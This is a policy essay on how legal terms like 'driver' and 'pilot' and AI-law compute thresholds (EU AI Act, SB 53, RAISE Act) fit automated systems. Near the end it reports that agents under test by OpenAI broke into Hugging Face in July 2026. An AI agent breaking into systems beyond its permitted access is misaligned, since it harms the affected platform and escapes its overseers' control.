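Drone regulators are dropping the word "pilot". Car regulators have mostly kept the word "driver" and changed what it refers to.

In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new American cars, how those standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The standards define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and no occupant of Google's car could fit that definition. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, because it was more reasonable to identify the driver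 as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

NHTSA pointed out that, even with software counted as the driver, Google would still have to show that its software met requirements designed around a human. One standard required the driver to work the brakes with a foot control. The agency could not interpret that requirement to cover software, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule. In this case the role-based term "driver" was easier to reinterpret than the description of a car part.

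NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards in 2022 to cover vehicles without manual controls, but such vehicles have needed exemptions from other standards. In 2020 the agency exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle, which had no room for people, from the requirements for mirrors and an ordinary windscreen. The law generally limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, mostly avoided the issue by buying ordinary cars and leaving the steering wheels in.

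The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which most European countries have joined, defines a driver as a person. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Governments have amended the convention twice to accommodate automation. The first amendment, in force since 2016, accepts driver-assistance systems that meet international technical standards or that the driver can override or switch off. The second, in force since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as met while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national law.

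The second amendment is a neat legal fiction that treats the requirement for a driver as met even when there is none. Governments could therefore agree to it without accepting that software is a driver or changing the many other articles that mention one. But the amendment applies only in the territory of the country whose rules the system meets, and it leaves each country to decide who must perform the duties that the convention gives to drivers.

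Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is probably the most thorough answer. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching it in order to step in immediately. If a system needs constant supervision, the person supervising it is still legally the driver.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for the way the car drives itself. A person in the car who could take over is the "user-in-charge". They cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, such as for speeding, but they still have to insure it and keep it roadworthy. If the car asks them to take over, this immunity ends after a set period. Cars that travel without a user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, need a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

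Regulators can fine the entity, order it to put things right or withdraw its authorisation. Parliament also kept some individual liability, so managers can commit a crime if the company gives false safety information. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it ages.

### Traffic tickets in California

California let driverless cars onto its roads before it had a working way to ticket them. A 2012 state law defined the operator of such a car as whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if nobody does, the person who causes the technology to engage. Ticketing someone for engaging the technology would be strange, and police generally ticketed the human at the wheel for moving violations. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They let it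 go without a ticket, explaining that their citation books had no box for "robot".

Since July 1, 2026, the police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must pass it within 72 hours to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the manufacturer's permit. The notice mainly gives the department evidence for deciding whether the company should keep operating and under what conditions, and it carries no fine.

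Texas managed this earlier and with less trouble. In 2017 its legislature provided that the owner of the automated driving system counts as the car's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. The two states had the same cars and much the same traffic rules, but they differed in how soon their legislatures gave the police someone they could realistically hold responsible.

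### Splitting up the driver's job

The role of driver has always included more than steering. A driver also has to stay sober, insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts, stop after a crash and help the injured, and accept punishment for mistakes. One person could do all of this, so lawmakers had no reason to list the duties separately. Automation takes over only steering and watching the road, so somebody has to decide which of the other duties still matter and who should have them.

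Some of a driver's duties can lapse. A ban on drink-driving doesn't apply to software, and neither do the rest breaks for truckers that Crootof and Ard discuss. Other duties can easily pass to a company, which can insure a car at least as well as its owner can. Some need more thought because they relied on a person being there. An empty car can call an ambulance but can't put pressure on a wound. The British Act and Part 108 both split the driver's or pilot's job into parts and assign each one, though Part 108 assigns many more of them to the equipment.

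This works because road and aviation law are mostly concerned with whether the journey is safe and whether somebody pays if it isn't. Rules that demand human judgment over weapons are different because their purpose is to have a person decide. Responsibility for safety can remain when there is no pilot or driver, but a requirement for a person at the controls can't be met, so regulators who kept that requirement to preserve responsibility ended up granting waivers.

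Keeping a person in the driver's role after the machine has taken over the driving can also be unfair. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself in Arizona struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A test operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable and charged the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had apparently been looking at a phone, so the charge had some basis. But Uber had chosen how the car's software braked and had decided to have one person monitor it alone.

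A fine that would make a motorist slow down means little to a robotaxi operator, but a regulator can stop the operator's whole fleet at once. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company soon halted driverless service across the country. No traffic court could do the equivalent to human drivers, because they drive independently and hold separate licences. The threat of suspension gives companies a strong incentive to operate safely, although a regulator may hesitate to suspend a company that millions of people depend on for transport.

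### How the limits and the roles have held up

Among the drone rules, the line-of-sight limit had the worst coverage, since it ruled out long flights even after sensors had made some of them safe. The 250-gram threshold still exempts drones that do little damage when they fall, though it now also exempts some quite capable ones. The role-based rules had poor coverage too. The rule of one pilot per drone became over-inclusive, as it required 40 people for work that four could do. Rules written for a "driver" became under-inclusive, as they left Californian police with no one to cite when a driverless car committed an offence. Both problems arose because the drafters had assumed one person per vehicle.

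The weight limits in drone rules have never needed interpreting. "Driver" became ambiguous as soon as Google removed the steering wheel from its self-driving car, although NHTSA resolved much of the ambiguity in a letter within three months. "Remote pilot in command" stayed clear on paper but described less and less of what the person did.

Counting changes to a rule's text is a misleading way to measure its upkeep. The 55-pound ceiling has stood since 2012, and Part 107 still requires a pilot and line of sight, but the FAA has had to issue waivers and exemptions throughout. The Vienna Convention's requirement for a driver lasted nearly half a century before automation forced the first amendment, because driving had changed so little. Once driving changed, governments amended the treaty twice in about six years. Making companies responsible may reduce this work somewhat, since a company can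 replace its software or staff without a new regulation. But the numbers in Part 108 would need regular updating, and the FAA's record with the final rule doesn't suggest it would update them quickly.

Anyone can check a drone's weight on a kitchen scale. Anyone can also see that a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, but it is much harder to find out why it did what it did, because the company holds the recordings. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report about the San Francisco crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Ordinary cars that steer themselves under a person's supervision are also hard to check, because a police officer at the roadside sees someone in the driver's seat and can't tell whether that person or the software was driving a minute earlier.

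## Training-compute thresholds and model categories in AI law

Car regulators could start from a word that everybody understood and adjust it for cars without steering wheels. The European Union had no such word for what it wanted to regulate. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act left out general-purpose models. Lawmakers later added a category for them, replaced the Act's definition of AI, and made the number of arithmetic operations used in training the main way to identify the models that need the strictest rules. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

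### What the 2021 draft left out

The draft Act defined AI as software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex, which included machine learning (including deep learning), logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods. The Commission could update the annex without a new law. National governments and many companies wanted a narrower definition based on machine learning, for legal certainty, while the European Parliament wanted one general enough to include future systems. The final Act drops the list and covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

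The 2021 annex's list of techniques would still have covered ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, because ChatGPT runs on deep learning. The technology-neutral part of the draft, which sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, became outdated in nineteen months. Under it, a program that screened job applicants or marked exams was high-risk and had to meet detailed requirements. ChatGPT's underlying model had no single purpose, since it could screen an applicant, mark an exam or write a poem. Apart from a duty to tell people that they were talking to a machine, the draft imposed almost nothing on it until somebody built it into a high-risk product.

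Legislators responded with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such".

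The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models did depart from technological neutrality, as its critics said, but without it the Act would have entered into force in August 2024 with almost no duties for the companies that made the most widely used AI. This doesn't mean that technology-specific law generally lasts longer. The chapter helped because it widened the Act's scope and because it defines a general-purpose model rather loosely. Its numerical thresholds are much more precise, and they have held up less well.

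### Three thresholds

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides it is equivalent to one that does. Capabilities are "high impact" when they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. In December 2023 the Commission expected this to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

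President Biden's 2023 order set its general reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Both were interim figures that the Commerce Secretary could replace. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by the research group Epoch AI, lists xAI's Grok 3 as the first model in Epoch's database above 10^26. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. California has since adopted 10^26 in a law that also has a revenue test.

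The EU's other threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Act's definition gives no figure, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that it was unclear whether GPT-3 or even GPT-2 would qualify. In July 2025, about two weeks before the rules applied, the Commission published guidelines under which a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23, would count, but GPT-2 would not. The test is indicative, though. A model that only transcribes speech can exceed 10^23 and still fall outside the category because it doesn't perform a wide range of tasks.

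The list of modalities settled whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora would be covered, which Kumar and Manning could not tell in April 2025 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The list could cause new doubts later, for instance about a model that mainly controls robots. "Text" has so far been broad enough for AI agents that operate computers, because they mostly do it by writing commands. EU legislators were more careful about modality in their ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers "images, videos, audio or similar material".

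The guidelines also treat a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did.

### How to count the operations

For a language model, there is a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. During training, the computer makes a prediction for each token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

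Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B has about 340 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on about 9 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25

That puts it above the EU's systemic-risk line. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters, because the others take no part in the arithmetic. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any given token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller number gives 3.3 × 10^24, well under the line, while the larger one would give 6 × 10^25, well over it.

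A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week does 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations would take about 4,100 chips running for three months. Chips run below full speed in real training, so a developer would need more of them.

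Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argued that later adjustments usually took about 1% as much computation, and that developers repeat them too often for measurement to be practical. The EU chose a wider count. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act includes all activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material).

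Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the total should also include compute used for discarded training runs and for training any larger model that the developer built to teach the new one. Otherwise, they say, companies that want a low number will move work into whatever the rules exempt. The three would exempt work that only makes a model safer, so that the rule doesn't discourage it, and open models and data that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded branches. The difference could easily move a model across a threshold.

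### How compute and capability came apart

In a joint analysis, Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind write that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting the Act, and that more pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. They argue that this relationship has been breaking down since.

Part of the reason is that algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If that rate has held for the three years since, there have been four doublings, and a developer could now match a model trained with 10^25 operations at that time using a sixteenth as many, or about 6 × 10^23. The estimate is a few years old and the real figure could be quite different,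 but the estimate would have to be very wrong for the threshold to mark the same level of capability as it did in 2023.

Developers have also put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and rewards a model for good answers to problems. OpenAI's o1 was probably a version of GPT-4o with extra training of this kind, which likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The extra training and longer reasoning before each answer raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. A compute total that weights both kinds of training equally therefore understates the capability of a model like o1.

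This advantage may shrink with scale. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, roughly 10^26 operations, but according to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, this doesn't seem to have improved performance much. Either way, the argument for leaving out later training because it is only 1% of total compute no longer holds.

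Reinforcement learning also exposes a weakness in the rule for modified models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition paper at the start of this training and 71% after it, and the training used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training. If another company had trained DeepSeek's model this way, it would have been below the one-third line and would not have become the provider of a new model, even though it had greatly changed what the model could do. The line is also very high for large models. A third of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25, which by itself exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

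In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a large "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute budget. Epoch AI notes that regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student, although much of what the student can do comes from the compute used to train the teacher.

Inference compute, which a trained model uses each time it answers, is the biggest gap because the EU count stops at deployment. Ord cites estimates that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute, though the gains often level off. On those figures, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations and given ten times as much inference compute would perform like one trained with between 9 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. In a real case, DeepSeek's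 R1 matched o1's reported performance after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*.

High running costs limit how widely people can use such a model, but Ord points out that somebody who wants help with a few dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon, doesn't need to run it at scale. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows that the thresholds in the EU Act and the Biden order don't count inference. Inference is also becoming more important. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put yearly growth at 4.6 times for capacity to run AI agents, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall.

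Tools also add to a model's capability. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files, databases and other software, which makes it much better at programming without further training. This is a problem for laws that regulate "models". Caputo argues that the word was reasonable when legislators chose it but has become a liability as systems and agents become significant sources of risk. The EU has partly addressed this problem. Since July 2026, its AI Office has had sole authority, outside certain sectors, over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

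### How many models cross the lines

While the link between training compute and capability has weakened, the number of models above each threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list ends with releases from mid-2025, so the number is higher now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold within months.

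| Threshold | Models known in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 (Epoch AI, May) | |
| 10^25 | 33 (Epoch AI, mid-year) | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 | 2 (Kumar and Manning, April) | About 30 by the start of 2027 (Epoch AI); 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |

Epoch AI's estimate for the start of 2027 ranges from 10 to 80, depending on investment and on how many companies compete at the top. Kumar and Manning caution that their totals don't correspond directly to the number of models the Act covers, because some developers never offer their models in Europe, while companies that modify models could add to the number.

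Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to oversee any model with certain dangerous abilities, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. On the rough calculation above, the equivalent of 10^25 would now be about 6 × 10^23, and the Commission could have hundreds of models to supervise. The growth of training runs is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to oversee only the most advanced models. In 2023, 10^25 was a fifth of the compute used to train Gemini Ultra, the year's largest model. By February 2025, it was about a forty-sixth of what xAI had used for Grok 3.

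The Act's definition supports raising the threshold, because "high impact" means matching the most advanced models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's figures suggest the law could do this by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with no need to amend the number. However, companies would need to know how much compute their competitors had used, which they rarely disclose, so a regulator would probably have to publish the figure and keep it up to date.

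Raising the threshold would also exclude models that are still capable. A model that could help with a cyberattack in 2024 can still help with one after other companies build better models, though defences may have improved. The EU has not clearly chosen between the two aims, and no single threshold can serve both for long.

### The case for counting compute anyway

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler largely accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, but reply that thresholds should be used only to choose which models regulators look at first. They argue that a developer's obligations should then depend mainly on tests of the model and an assessment of its risks.

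Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it in advance, unlike a test score or the number of users. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer bought without seeing the model or the data. Training above 10^25 operations also costs tens of millions of dollars, so the threshold exempts universities and small firms without a legal definition of "small". Alternatives that track risk more closely, such as a direct estimate of risk, are much harder to measure.

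Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker and less risky model. Nvidia's H20 chip followed that pattern, but for AI models the argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Ansari cites four ways to get advanced capabilities from a model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and extending inference. Developers mostly use these methods to save money and improve performance, so the threshold loses coverage even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

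Still, the defence holds up against most of the evidence. Over-inclusion matters less in a first screen, since the provider of a harmless model has only paid for some evaluations and paperwork. Despite the weaknesses it lists, Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. The serious errors are models that fall below the threshold, as R1 did. Because R1 was far above 10^23, the lighter duties for general-purpose models could still apply to it, but only a further decision by the Commission could impose the stricter ones. The defence therefore works in the EU only if the Commission corrects the screen's mistakes.

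### Whether anyone has repaired them

The Act lets the Commission change the training-compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. This is a stronger duty than in most of the EU digital laws that Schrepel reviewed, although the Commission still decides what is necessary.

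On July 27, 2026, the text still set the threshold at 10^25 and showed no amendment. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The hesitation may be partly reasonable, since companies had already planned around the figure and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act and entered into force on July 27, postponed most duties for high-risk systems by a year or more, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, it left the rules on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) unaffected, so the Act's one major revision to date changed no compute threshold.

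The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's number of parameters, training data, input and output types, test results and number of users. This power is the natural remedy for a model like R1, but it is unclear whether the Commission has ever used it.

Capability tests are the remaining option. A model legally qualifies if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But Article 51 doesn't specify a test or a score. In 2025, the Commission's research centre published a proposal for identifying such capabilities, as one of six outside studies. A score written into the law would become outdated as models improve. GPT-4o scored 50% on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems,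 and o1 scored 95%, so a pass mark chosen for one generation of models would have been of little use for the next. Scores also depend on how much inference compute the tester allows. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing at the largest amount that the provider offers customers, which seems sensible and requires no change to the threshold.

### Models that companies have not released

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and exposed a gap in the law that changing the compute threshold would not close. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that models like OpenAI's may escape the chapter's duties, however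 much compute went into them, because the developer had not put them on the market.

The extent of the gap is disputed. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act covers AI systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, which narrows the gap if the company later releases the model. A model that a company builds only for its own use is a harder case. Legislators took the condition from product law, which assumes a product can do little harm outside the company until somebody sells it. That was a fair assumption about a chatbot in 2023, but an agent with internet access can do such harm without being sold.

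On August 2, 2026, soon after the break-in, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Huxiu reports that by the end of that month the Commission had sent information requests about systemic risk to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It needed no new threshold to send them, since all of these companies sell models trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP.

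### How the thresholds have held up

The general-purpose category has kept its coverage best. Its definition fits the models behind reasoning systems, video generators and coding agents, all of which appeared or spread after legislators wrote it. The 10^25 threshold now covers models that are no longer near the frontier and misses some that reach high capability through distillation or long inference.

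The numerical compute thresholds have kept their meaning. The EU's phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for training" has also kept its meaning, better than Caputo expected. He thought it would have to be stretched quite far to cover reasoning models, but the recital includes anything intended to improve a model before deployment, and reinforcement learning fits that description fairly easily. The phrase can't cover the computation that people use after release. The terms "model" and "placed on the market" have become less clear than the thresholds or the phrase.

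The EU threshold has not been amended, but the Commission had to publish guidelines before anyone could apply the chapter with confidence, and those will need updating too. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and counting methods every three to six months. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, which supports reviewing this often. An AI company that finds the EU threshold too low has a reason to ask for a higher one, as the computer industry did with export limits, but nobody has a commercial reason to ask for a lower one.

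Training compute leaves records, but outsiders find it hard to check. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers publish too little, it works backwards from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch can't say whether another 22 models are above the threshold. The Commission can demand the documents. Erben and colleagues suggest that it compare the compute count based on parameters with the one based on hardware, protect whistleblowers, and monitor large computing clusters in case a company doesn't declare a training run.

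These methods work well for one long training run in one data centre. They work less well as developers spread the computation over teacher models, synthetic data and repeated rounds of later training, some of which may have happened at another company. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that pays to query another company's closed model often doesn't know how much compute went into the answers, so it can only give the regulator an estimate.

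## Laws that apply to companies instead of models

Legislators who use a compute threshold have to decide which computation counts, and developers keep changing how they train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating the company instead. A developer whose yearly spending on AI research, or just on computing, passed a set figure would have duties covering all its work on advanced AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the list of leading companies changes much more slowly than models and training methods, and that even legislators without technical training can follow it.

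In some industries, American law already regulates companies instead of products. Regulators supervise banks, for example, because a failure inside a bank can make its products dangerous overnight. Drug companies need approval for each drug, since a pill that has left the factory generally doesn't become riskier when something goes wrong at the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks.

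### The case against model triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan repeat some familiar criticisms of compute thresholds, but they also raise questions that legislators have hardly begun to address. If models start learning continuously after release, training never ends, and legislators have to either count all the computation a model ever uses or choose a cutoff. A company might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model should be covered because of where its design came from, and whether it matters if human researchers did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they expect American states to answer them differently, so that a model could be covered in one state and not in the next.

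A law could avoid counting by applying to any model with dangerous abilities. But then a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for such abilities. That would be a bad incentive, because the public relies on developers' own tests for much of what it knows about the risks.

One persuasive argument for regulating companies instead of models is that some risks don't come from any one model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training technique, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. A company might own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows a lot. A regulator who examined either one alone might not be worried, but the two together could be dangerous.

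Covering the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on whatever models it was training, storing or running.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The phrase means work on advanced models, trained on broad data, that is meant to produce general reasoning ability at or above the level of a typical person. The trigger is therefore only partly company-based, because a regulator still has to know what kind of AI the money is for. But the regulator needs only a rough idea of the whole research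 programme and doesn't have to measure each model.

### Small firms, fixed sums and reorganisations

The $1 billion trigger would miss a start-up that spends $20 million a year and distils a model that can do most of what the leading models could do a year earlier, however dangerous that model was. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say company-based regulation might not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, though it would still be necessary for the leading firms. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, beyond heavy investment in protecting infrastructure.

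Missing distilled models is a serious gap in laws that apply to companies, but compute thresholds usually miss them too. This is a reason to prefer tests of what a model can do over either kind of trigger, though such tests are difficult.

A fixed monetary threshold also goes out of date. Inflation and growing AI budgets bring in companies that the law wasn't meant to cover, and cheaper training lets some companies that should be covered drop out by doing the same work for less. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) shows how cheaper training could have weakened SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At first the cost condition would have made no difference, because any model that large cost more than $100 million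 to train. As computing got cheaper, the cost of training models far above 10^26 operations could have fallen below $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered them. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

Legislators can adjust the figure for inflation by linking it to a price index, but no index exists for the falling cost of dangerous abilities. This matters less to Ball and Ramakrishnan than to someone targeting a fixed level of danger, because they want to cover the leading companies, which will probably spend any savings on better models.

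Finally, a company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it. They also expect attempts to be obvious, since only five to ten American firms build frontier models. Export officials have a much harder job, because any number of unknown companies can buy chips. Ordinary partnerships may cause more trouble than evasion. If a cloud company pays for a start-up's computing in return for a minority stake, neither controls the other, and it isn't clear whose spending it is.

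### The California and New York laws

No American state has adopted the proposal in its pure form. California and New York combine a compute figure with a revenue figure.

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner, so revenue moved to a subsidiary still counts.

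Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, notify the state of "critical safety incidents" and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. A large frontier developer must do more:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- explain in the framework how it tests for catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models and manages models it uses internally
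- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces these thresholds with California's two figures and copies most of the duties in California's law.

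| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenues above $500 million last year, with affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
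| Who reviews the definitions | Department of Technology, by January 1, 2027 and every year after | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, in a yearly report from 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and both reserve these fines for large developers. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners every two years and to pay a share of the new office's costs. The Department of Financial Services already supervises the state's banks and insurers, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison.

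In Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, however, passing the financial threshold brings a company's whole AI programme under the law. The revenue test in California and New York does almost the opposite. A company must first have a model above 10^26 operations, and the test then exempts smaller firms from the stricter duties. Most duties also apply only to models above that line. If a large developer distils a small model and it causes a serious incident, California encourages but doesn't require the developer to report it. Ball and Ramakrishnan had discussed laws with a compute trigger and company-wide duties, and thought such laws could be a sensible intermediate step, though they would keep some of the drawbacks of a model trigger.

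Spending and revenue tests can also cover different companies. A start-up that had raised billions and sold nothing would meet the $1 billion spending test but not the $500 million revenue test. Because California considers the computation that the developer itself used, a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model apparently isn't a frontier developer.

California's legislators seem to have known about the gap for small firms, since they wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. But according to a California Assembly committee analysis, they also raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns.

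*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested, recommended ways to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace what they measure. SB 53 partly does this by requiring the Department of Technology to consider each year whether the definitions still fit frontier AI, whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. But the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definitions. New York's office can write rules to implement its Act, but the threshold figures are in the statute there too.

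### Federal attempts to override the states

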